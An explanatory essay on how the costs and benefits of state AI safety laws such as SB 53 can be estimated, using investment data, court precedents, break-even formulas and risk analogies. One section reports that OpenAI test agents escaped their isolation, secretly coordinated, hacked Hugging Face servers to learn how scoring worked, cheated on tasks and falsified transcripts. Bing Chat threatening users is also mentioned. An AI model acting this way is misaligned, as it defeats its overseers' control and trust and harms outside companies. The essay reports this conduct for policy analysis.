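The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, assumed that without the state laws, companies would adopt AI faster and become more productive, which would increase tax revenue.

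Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so $561 billion in revenue would require about $3.3 trillion of extra output. This is a little under 1% of what the country is likely to produce over the period. AI in general could conceivably have an effect that large, but CCIA attributes it to removing state laws. The estimate depends on how much those laws slow adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA used its own assumptions about this instead of an independent estimate.

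The total also covers every kind of state AI law. CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and SB 53 is only one of those. SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish a safety framework, which gives a hospital little reason to hesitate when choosing scheduling software. The estimate would be more relevant to frontier AI if CCIA had estimated the effect of frontier laws separately.

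### What share prices can show

Economists can use an event study to estimate a rule's effect without waiting years for investment figures. They measure how much a company's share price changes around an announcement and subtract the change they would expect from the movement of the rest of the market. The remainder shows how investors think the rule will affect the company's future profits.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, uses this method to study the AI Act proposal of April 2021. When the Commission announced the proposal, returns were higher for companies that did more business in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster. The effect was stronger for companies with high-risk AI or compliance experience. Some of these companies, whose competitors did less business in the EU, later earned a larger share of their revenue there.

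This suggests that investors expected the act to favour companies that already understood European regulation, which counts against the claim that they expected the proposal to hurt every AI company in Europe. It doesn't show that the act increased investment overall, because one company's gain may have been another's loss.

No comparable study of SB 1047 or SB 53 seems to exist. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 would be hard to study this way because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time. Google's and Meta's shares did trade, but both companies are so large that a small effect would be impossible to detect. A company worth $2 trillion whose share price moves by 1.5% on an ordinary day gains or loses $30 billion, which would hide a compliance cost of even $500 million.

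Uncertainty about future rules might matter more than the rules themselves. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how much managers and analysts discussed AI in conference calls with investors. He argues that uncertain regulation makes investors demand higher returns from companies exposed to AI. Those companies then have to pay more to raise money, so some projects are no longer worthwhile. But the opportunities AI creates tend to lower those returns.

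Fear of regulation is also hard to separate from fear of AI. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds a link between share returns and news about some AI risks but not others. The peaks in AI risk news come mostly from stories about policy, including the AI Act, state laws and voluntary safety commitments. An investor who sold shares after such a story may have disliked the policy or learned something alarming about the technology.

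Investors can also face uncertainty when there is no rule. In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the government's habit of reacting case by case had a "chilling effect" on research. He expected the two sides to make peace within 48 hours and then quarrel again six weeks later. He offered no measurements, but if he's right, blocking legislation wouldn't necessarily reassure investors, because a clear law might deter them less than a series of unpredictable interventions.

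### Anthropic's share-offering filing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the document that a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Several of the risks concern regulation:

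- AI laws are changing quickly in many places, which makes it uncertain how Anthropic can develop, release and sell its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
- Anthropic's public position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports.
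- A serious accident at any frontier developer could cause "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business too, even if its own models were not involved.

The filing shows that Anthropic considers regulation worth warning investors about, but it doesn't show that any rule has made the company invest less. Companies list possible problems partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if something goes wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

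The warning about accidents complicates the case against safety rules. If a disaster at one company would bring harsh regulation for the whole industry, a rule that prevented the disaster could protect investment. The political warning differs from the usual complaint about safety laws because the company fears that officials might punish it for its views on safety.

### Record spending in 2026

AI companies have spent record amounts since SB 53 took effect, and regulation has not stopped investors from funding Anthropic. The company spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, thezvi reports.

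Record spending doesn't show how high spending would have been without the rules. If spending would have grown by 80% without a rule and grew by 70% with it, the rule reduced investment despite the record. Likewise, if investors lost faith in AI next year and spending fell by half, that wouldn't show that safety rules had caused the fall.

Current spending also reflects past decisions. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. The blogger thezvi puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Either way, Anthropic would have to keep paying for much of this capacity even if a new law made it wish it hadn't signed. An effect on investment might therefore show up first in developers' new contracts.

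Total spending also hides effects on smaller companies. A rule could discourage new competitors from starting while a few large companies invested more every year, and the millions lost would barely change a total in the billions. SB 53 exempts small companies from its main duties, which makes this less likely, but record spending by Anthropic can't rule it out.

### Can a safety rule increase investment?

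Rules can increase investment if they make customers more willing to buy AI or investors more certain about the future. A hospital might buy more AI software if it trusted the independent checks on that software. Frontier Economics' estimate of this effect for the UK was only indicative.

A rule can also increase one kind of investment while reducing another. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The developer may spend too little on safety because the businesses and their customers get part of the benefit. A legal minimum makes it spend more, but a very strict minimum reduces profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy considers everyday failures such as toxic language or bad advice, not catastrophic risk. The result is also theoretical, so it doesn't show how strict a real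 rule would have to be before developers left.

The share-price study of the AI Act is the best evidence that some companies can gain from regulation. Anthropic's behaviour fits that finding. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the bill became law, although it said it would prefer federal rules (Anthropic, 2025). A developer that expected the law to drive away its investors would probably not have endorsed it.

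This doesn't show that SB 53 is good for investment in general. Anthropic presents itself as a company that cares about safety, and a law that makes rivals publish safety frameworks may help it compete. Anthropic already had such a framework, so the law required less new work from it than from a company without one. The evidence that regulation increases total AI investment is therefore even weaker than the evidence that regulation reduces it.

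### The net-neutrality cases

US courts have had to judge rival predictions about investment before, in disputes over net neutrality. In 2015 the FCC barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. To do this, it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, which brought it under stricter regulation. The providers argued they would invest less in their networks as a result.

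The FCC replied that demand and competition mattered more to investment than legal classification. It also expected open access to encourage other businesses to create new online services, which would increase demand for faster connections. Even if providers invested less, it expected gains elsewhere to outweigh the loss.

In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2016), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rules by two votes to one. The judges accepted the FCC's prediction about investment because the agency had considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion on a subject it knew well. They did not decide for themselves whether investment would fall. Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented in part, thought the FCC's reasoning about investment was inadequate.

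After a change of president, the FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 and predicted the opposite. It relied partly on calculations by the economist Hal Singer, who found that the largest providers had invested 5.6% less in 2016 than in 2014. Free Press, a group that supported the rules, calculated that investment had risen by about 5% in the two years after the FCC adopted them.

They reached different results partly because they counted different things. Singer left out AT&T's spending in Mexico and adjusted for a change in how the phone company Sprint accounted for handsets it leased to customers. Both corrections were sensible, since neither item had much to do with American broadband rules. But he only compared investment before and after the rules, so the fall could have had other causes. The FCC also cited studies that tried to estimate what would have happened without the rules,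 and its opponents criticised the studies' methods.

The D.C. Circuit accepted the new prediction too, in *Mozilla Corporation v. FCC* (2019). The FCC had acknowledged that the studies were imperfect and explained why it found some more convincing than others. The two decisions show that an agency can win with either prediction if it deals openly with the evidence on both sides, but they don't establish whether net neutrality reduced investment. An agency that dismisses the studies it dislikes can lose, as *Business Roundtable* shows, at least where a statute requires it to consider investment.

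The FCC restored the rules in 2024, but in January 2025 another appeals court struck them down because it disagreed with the FCC's reading of the communications statute. After *Loper Bright*, the FCC could lose on that ground even if its prediction about investment was reasonable.

The *Mozilla* judges were much less lenient with the FCC on public safety. Santa Clara County in California had warned the FCC that emergency services depended on reliable internet access. In 2018 Verizon slowed the county firefighters' connection while they were fighting a wildfire. The FCC suggested that regulators could deal with providers' misconduct after it happened, but the judges pointed out that this would not help someone who had already died. They let most of the repeal stand but sent the public safety issue back to the FCC, because it had not properly considered the danger to the public.

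## How can the benefit of preventing a rare harm be shown?

An agency that takes safety seriously still has to show that its rule would make the public safer. For frontier AI, the record of past disasters provides very little evidence. In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, no AI model has caused a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 describes. Suppose that the chance of one is the same every year. Even if it were 53%, four years without one would happen about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the annual probability is about 53%. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the bound to 26%, and it would take almost 300 to lower it to 1%.

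The true yearly risk is probably far below 53%, and the record is evidence against the highest estimates. If the risk were 25% a year, the chance of four years without the harm would be only about 1 in 3. But four years is too short a record to tell the lower values apart. The chance of four such years is 96.1% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99.6% if it is 0.1%. Someone who started out thinking these two risks equally likely would now give the 1% risk a probability of 49% and the 0.1% risk a probability of 51%.

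The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. The models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022, so years in which weaker models did not cause the harm may be a poor guide to the risk next year.

### The break-even formula

The break-even analysis that Circular A-4 recommends for such cases comes down to one formula. A rule repays its costs if:

**e × p × H > C + L**

- *p* is the chance of the disaster in a year without the rule.
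- *H* is the loss the disaster would cause.
- *e* is the share of the risk that the rule removes.
- *C* is the yearly cost of compliance.
- *L* is the yearly social cost of lost investment, which is usually much smaller than the fall in investment itself.

The table uses an invented example in which a disaster would cost $100 billion and a rule costs companies $50 million a year to follow. It shows how much of the risk the rule must remove to break even.

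| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm | If no investment is lost | If lost investment costs society $450 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion a year | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1% | $100 million a year | 50% | 500%, which is impossible |

The same rule looks well worth its cost in one corner of the table and can't be worth it in the opposite corner. The disaster and the compliance cost are the same in both, and only *p* and *L* differ. Supporters and critics of AI rules disagree most about those two numbers. The compliance cost, which is the easiest to count, matters much less. If it doubled to $100 million, the 50% in the top row would rise only to 55%.

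An analyst who can't choose between the two probabilities might give each an even chance. The average is 0.55%, so the rule would have to remove 9% of the risk if no investment were lost and 91% if investment were lost. These results are much closer to those for the higher probability than to those for the lower one, so people who give the high estimate an even chance should act largely as if it were true.

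### Tests of what models can do

Developers and outside evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into a computer system or plan the production of a virus. These capability evaluations are the most direct evidence about a particular model, and they are most useful for estimating *H*, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software could do more damage than one that can't. They are less useful for estimating *p*, which also depends on whether anyone tries to misuse the model, whether the safeguards stop them, and whether the attack works outside a laboratory.

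Evaluators can learn something about *e* by running the same test with and without a safeguard. If a model completes 40% of the dangerous tasks without a filter and 10% with it, the filter cuts success on that test by three-quarters. It would reduce the real danger by less if attackers spent longer than the evaluators did looking for a way around it, or switched to another company's model.

### The Hugging Face attack

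In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked real systems during a test of how well they could hack. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. Without any person telling them to, they then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

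Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the behaviour of the models' agents, the separate copies working on each task. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that the testers didn't know were impossible, and they looked for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject answers obtained by cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

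The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The harm OpenAI describes is far below SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe, so the attack was at most a near miss.

The incident is still important evidence. AI agents cooperated without permission, escaped their isolation, attacked an outside company and tried to falsify the record of what they had done. Before July, a critic could have called all four speculative. An agency that had to convince a court that the danger was real could now cite them. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last one.

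Turning near misses into a probability is much harder. An analyst needs to know how many happen and what fraction would become catastrophes. METR has counted 44 cases in which leading developers' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or faked a result, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But an agent that fakes a result is much less alarming than one that attacks another company. With 40 serious incidents a year, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would be about 4% if 1 in 1,000 incidents became one and 0.04% if 1 in 100,000 did, and no one knows which fraction is closer to the truth.

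The investigation had limits too. The team spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from July 7 to July 13. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators wrote that the removals didn't affect their conclusions except where noted. Because there was so much material, they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team checked. If agents can tamper with the record of a test, evaluators have to be more careful with the scores as well.

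The timeline gives a rare hint about *e*. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't grasp how significant this was. SB 53 was already in force, and a report within 15 days would have reached California's emergency office in mid-June, weeks before the attack. But OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognise the agents' behaviour as a reportable incident under the law, and the officials would have had to respond in a way that helped. A reporting duty might therefore prevent this kind of failure, but the attack doesn't show how often it would.

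### Asking the experts

When there is too little data, analysts often ask specialists for estimates. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10%.

These answers can't go straight into the break-even formula. The researchers were considering human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, while SB 53 also covers disasters that kill a few dozen people. Most of them also gave one figure for the whole future. A 5% risk is about 0.05% a year if spread evenly over a century but 0.26% a year over 20 years, so the choice of period alone changes the expected annual harm fivefold.

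The answers may also be biased. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* lists several possible reasons. People tend to overstate very small probabilities, give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind, and change their answers when the question is framed differently. Lashkari also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who thought the survey concentrated on how much people should worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. Another critic he quotes, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, called the work behind the survey part of a "well-funded panic campaign".

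The critics make a fair point about the framing, but they don't offer a better estimate. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people who know the technology consider the danger serious, but weak evidence for choosing between 1% and 0.1% a year, the choice that mattered in the table.

### Fault trees

Engineers can sometimes estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have each happened before. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the accident back to the failures that could cause it, and combine the probabilities of those failures.

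This example of a fault tree has a single branch and uses invented numbers. Ten people a year try to use a model to make a biological weapon. One in 10 gets past the safeguards, 1 in 50 of those manages to produce the weapon, and 1 in 5 of those releases it, so the yearly chance of a release is about 0.4%. If a rule made companies improve their safeguards so that only 1 person in 20 got past them, the chance would fall to 0.2%, and *e* would be 50%. A fault tree can therefore estimate *p* and *e* together, and critics can challenge each number separately.

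The tree's great weakness is that it may omit the path a real accident takes. OpenAI's agents communicated through a service meant for installing software, and a tree drawn in June might well have left that out. The barriers may also fail together. If three barriers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If whatever defeats the first barrier also defeats the others, the chance is 1 in 100. The second case is much more likely when agents share what they have learned.

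### What insurers charge

An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so its prices might be better evidence than a survey. If an insurer charged $2 million a year to cover a $100 million loss, it would presumably put the annual chance of paying below 2%. A discount for developers that hired outside auditors would also be evidence about *e*.

Insurance prices have so far been little help in estimating catastrophic AI risk, because ordinary policies typically exclude it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects this to continue unless governments intervene. He favours requiring the main developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a specialised insurer they jointly own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the idea, though he also describes how insurers have underpriced risks to win customers.

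Even an accurate insurance price would measure only part of the harm. The insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, and a developer has little reason to buy cover for losses larger than everything it owns. A premium for $1 billion of cover would contain almost no information about the chance of a $100 billion disaster. To price a new kind of disaster, an insurer would also have to rely on the same evaluations, near misses and expert opinions as everyone else.

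### The least-known number

The number with the least evidence behind it on the benefit side of the formula is *e*. Evaluations and near misses are mostly evidence about the danger. To estimate *e*, an analyst has to compare what happens with the rule to what happens without it, but can observe only one of the two.

The estimate of *e* can be split into three parts. Suppose that the developers a rule covers account for 80% of the risk, and that half of that comes from developers who take new precautions because of the rule, since the others already took them. If the new precautions remove 10% of the risk from the developers who adopt them, *e* is 80% × 50% × 10%, or 4%. This is just short of the 5% needed in the most favourable case in the table. A rule can therefore achieve little even if the precaution it requires works well, because many developers may already take it. For example, SB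 53's duty to publish a safety framework can't have changed much at Anthropic, which already had one.

Researchers who model AI risk usually assume a value for the effect of safety work. Gan calculates what would happen if a laboratory moved computing power from its customers to safety research early in a period of very rapid progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. In both, the safety work removes slightly less than half of the underlying hazard. That proportion follows from his assumption about how research turns into safety, and he says the scenarios rest on judgements of risk, not estimates. His results are useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions, but an agency couldn't cite the 24-point fall as evidence of what its rule would achieve.

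### How nuclear regulators use risk models

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on a similar problem for half a century. In 1975 it published the Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees and related methods to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Reviewers later found that the study had understated the uncertainty of its estimates, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. The study had warned that small leaks and human error could matter more than the large pipe breaks that most worried regulators. The study was therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for giving an exact probability.

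The NRC's backfit rule sets out when it may order changes to a plant that it has already licensed:

1. If the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or to comply with existing requirements, the NRC can order it without weighing the cost.
2. Otherwise, the change must bring a substantial increase in overall protection.
3. The increase must also justify the direct and indirect costs.

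The last two steps can block a measure against a very rare accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC's staff proposed fitting the emergency vents of 31 American reactors with filters to trap radioactive material if operators had to release gas. The staff admitted that the benefits they could quantify didn't cover the cost, but they recommended the filters anyway, mainly because an extra barrier would help if the risk models were wrong. In 2013 the commissioners ordered sturdier vents instead, and in 2015 they dropped the planned filter rule.

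An AI regulator could copy this structure by setting a minimum level of safety that developers must meet whatever it costs, and comparing costs and benefits for anything beyond it. The risk models would be harder to copy. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and reactor designs change slowly. Frontier developers replace their AI systems within months, and those systems, unlike reactor parts, may act to get around safety measures.

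### Break-even analysis for terrorism

Terrorists look for ways around safeguards, so counter-terrorism is a closer comparison in that respect. The Department of Homeland Security has often used break-even analysis because it couldn't predict attacks. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation (2008) applied this method to the department's rule requiring travellers to show a passport or similar document when entering the United States by land. They used a commercial model of terrorism risk, in which the expected loss from attacks was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule's benefits would equal its costs if it reduced that loss by 7% to 13%. If the true risk was half as large, the reduction would have to be 14% to 26%.

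Willis and LaTourrette calculated that checking passports would have to reduce the risk by 7% to justify its cost. They did not establish that it would, so officials still had to decide whether to believe it. The main danger of this method is that an agency that wants a rule can calculate the threshold and call it plausible without showing that the rule would meet it.

The same method can also provide evidence against a rule. Mark Stewart and John Mueller (2011) examined full-body scanners at American airports, which they expected to cost $1.2 billion a year. They assumed that a successful attack would cost $2 billion to $50 billion, and that scanners would remove only another 5% to 10% of the risk, because other security measures already stopped many attackers. On average, the scanners would be worth their cost only if terrorists attempted more than one attack every two years from American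 airports.

The most important choice in the scanner analysis was to count only the risk reduction that scanners added to existing security. The same applies when several AI laws overlap. The benefit of Illinois' audits is the risk they remove after developers have complied with California's and New York's laws and taken their own precautions. If each state claimed the whole reduction for its own law, the claims could add up to more than the original risk.

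### Losses without a clear limit

The invented disaster in the table cost $100 billion. A real one could be far worse, and economists disagree about how much weight the worst cases deserve. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion one and a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion one. Each adds $1 billion to the expected yearly harm, so the total keeps rising as the analyst includes rarer and larger disasters. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step, the two larger disasters would add only $100 million and $10 million, and the analyst could safely leave out even larger ones.

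Statisticians describe the first pattern as having a fat tail, because the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that disasters outside our experience tend to have fat tails. His argument has four steps:

1. An analyst has to estimate how widely outcomes vary from limited experience.
2. Experience contains few extreme events or none, so it can't fix their probability, and an honest analyst must leave more room for them.
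3. A lost dollar hurts more as people become poorer. In a formula economists often use, the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.
4. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected harm is infinite.

Weitzman called this result the Dismal Theorem, but he didn't propose that society should spend an infinite amount. An analyst can make the sum finite by putting a very large but limited value on the survival of civilisation, much as regulators put a value on a human life. The answer then depends heavily on that value and on how far into the tail the analyst looks. For climate change, Weitzman guessed at a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain, but thought they could matter more than the choice of discount rate.

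Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. The formula also has absurd consequences. If deflecting an asteroid that could wipe out humanity cost $10 trillion, society would have to pay even if the chance of a collision was one in a number with a million zeros. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that their tails were not fat enough to produce the infinite result.

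His most useful point for AI rules is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no measure that could change it. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, their existence is no reason to spend more on asteroid defence. An analyst should therefore estimate *e* separately for disasters of different sizes. If a reporting rule removes 10% of the risk of a $100 billion disaster with a yearly chance of 0.5%, it is worth $50 million a year. If it also removes 10% of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of 0.01%, it is worth another $100 million a year. If it does not reduce the risk of the larger disaster, the extra benefit is zero.

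Nordhaus is right that the infinite result is fragile, but it still isn't safe to ignore extreme events. He accepted that they are sometimes very important and that analysts should take great care to include them. His historical evidence is also less reassuring for AI than for climate change, because past economic collapses did not involve a technology that could act on its own.

### How much would it be worth spending?

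Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, avoids infinite values by starting from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a human life. At that value, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year of American output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. As a rough check, he points to Covid-19, when the United States lost almost 4% of its gross domestic product while limiting a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

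His model has a single danger, which arrives at the end of a decade. Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%. Half of this risk is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The risk that remains is:

**1% × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ]**

Here *n* is the total spending, measured in years of GDP. Under these assumptions the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. The risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

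| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The high figures don't depend on the moral importance of future generations, because the baseline excludes them. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

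Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. If the initial risk is 0.1% and the other values stay at their baseline, for example, the best amount is zero. The 33% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it shouldn't be read as the probability that safety spending is useless.

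In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put the minimum at about 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, though he said he couldn't give an exact figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, similarly estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it was only 1%. That estimate is for removing the risk completely, which no existing rule promises to do.

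These are estimates of what safety would be worth if money could buy it. Lashkari points out that it is unclear what the money would pay for. Many proposals for reducing AI risk would also slow the technology down, an effect that Jones's model leaves out. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, as a calculation based on the value of a life assumes. Because the probabilities are so uncertain, he suggests that society might prepare for the worst plausible estimate instead of the average, which could justify spending even more if the spending works.

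With Jones's values for extinction, the break-even formula gives a very different result. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A 1% risk over ten years is about 0.1% a year, so the expected harm is $3.4 trillion a year. A rule that costs $500 million a year, including lost investment, would break even by removing only about 0.015% of the risk, compared with 50% in the top row of the first table. Almost any rule that reduces the risk at all would be worth having. But a rule that increased the risk by 0.015%, perhaps by moving training to a country with weaker safeguards, would do about $500 million of harm a year on top of its cost. With losses this large, the main question is whether the rule reduces or increases the risk (whether *e* is above or below zero), and a higher estimate of the danger doesn't help answer it.

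## Who should bear the cost of not knowing?

When it's unclear from the evidence whether a rule does more good than harm, someone has to bear the consequences of a wrong guess. If regulators may act only after proving the danger, the public bears the risk of a disaster that an earlier rule would have prevented. If developers must prove that a model is safe before they train or release it, they and their customers lose any safe model whose safety can't be proved in time.

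### The case for proving harm first

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation, recommends what it calls strategic forbearance. Regulators would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, and study how AI behaves in use before writing special rules for it. ICLE thinks a rule written too early is likely to ban useful things and still miss the real harms. Waiting also has an "option value", because the regulator can still act next year with better information, whereas acting now may impose costs that nobody can recover.

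Mistakes of this kind are also hard to notice, because nobody sees the products that a bad rule prevented. The rule keeps the force of law, whereas customers can abandon a bad product. In January 2018 General Motors asked the federal road safety agency to exempt a self-driving car from standards written for human drivers. The agency took 15 months to ask for public comment on the request. GM withdrew it in 2020, before the agency had made a decision.

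Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) that European regulation treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". He credits America's lead in digital technology to Congress's decision in the 1990s to leave the internet largely unregulated. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis argued that slowing AI down would also leave people less protected from other disasters, because he expected AI to help them foresee and prevent those disasters.

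ICLE cites as its precedent a 2004 law on space tourism that barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people on board for a set period, unless there was a serious incident. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and get their consent. ICLE credits the law with helping a commercial space industry grow.

This precedent is weaker than it looks because the passengers had agreed to the risk, and the FAA kept its power to license launches to protect everyone else. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be more like the people on the ground, whose protection Congress never delayed to wait for evidence. A learning period can also be as hard to end as a regulation. Congress has extended the ban on passenger safety rules several times, most recently to 2028.

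Existing laws also leave a gap, because most of them punish a company after the harm, and no developer could pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth. Thierer wants strict cost-benefit analysis of AI rules, but he partly accepts this point. He is open to federal transparency requirements and would have federal standards bodies oversee the safety of frontier models.

### When developers hold the evidence

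*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding proof favours inaction when the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, though it fixed the problem. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. And a good record can mislead people, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights did before it broke apart on its tenth.

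Companies may have a reason not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down safety problems, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If regulators can act only on existing evidence, a developer that investigates its own models thoroughly makes regulation more likely.

The three researchers also compare the debate with earlier ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had broken with the company, described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

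These comparisons prove less than the argument about incentives. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded from many studies that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was denying evidence that existed. No comparable body of evidence shows that AI will cause a catastrophe. The warnings in these examples also all turned out to be right, and a fair sample would include false alarms.

The three draw a fairly modest conclusion, though. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register models and report incidents, because those rules produce the missing information. They call the risk of some unnecessary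 paperwork "practically negligible". They give no figure for it, but the official estimate for the Commerce Department's reporting proposal was only 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry.

### More proof for stronger rules

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers take a middle position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They think evidence should guide AI policy, and that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" measures against it. In their view, then, a government needs more proof for a more restrictive rule. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and many of the same colleagues added that governments should use policy to generate evidence, for example by protecting outside researchers who test models.

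*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice, counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. Its recommendations on transparency and incident reporting influenced SB 53.

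Casper and colleagues find the milestones that Bommasani's group proposed in 2024 too vague. These include a classification of AI risks and research on how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Casper's group finds them "extremely easy to agree with" but can't tell what would count as achieving them. It also criticises five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors for not listing their ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article was later given a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

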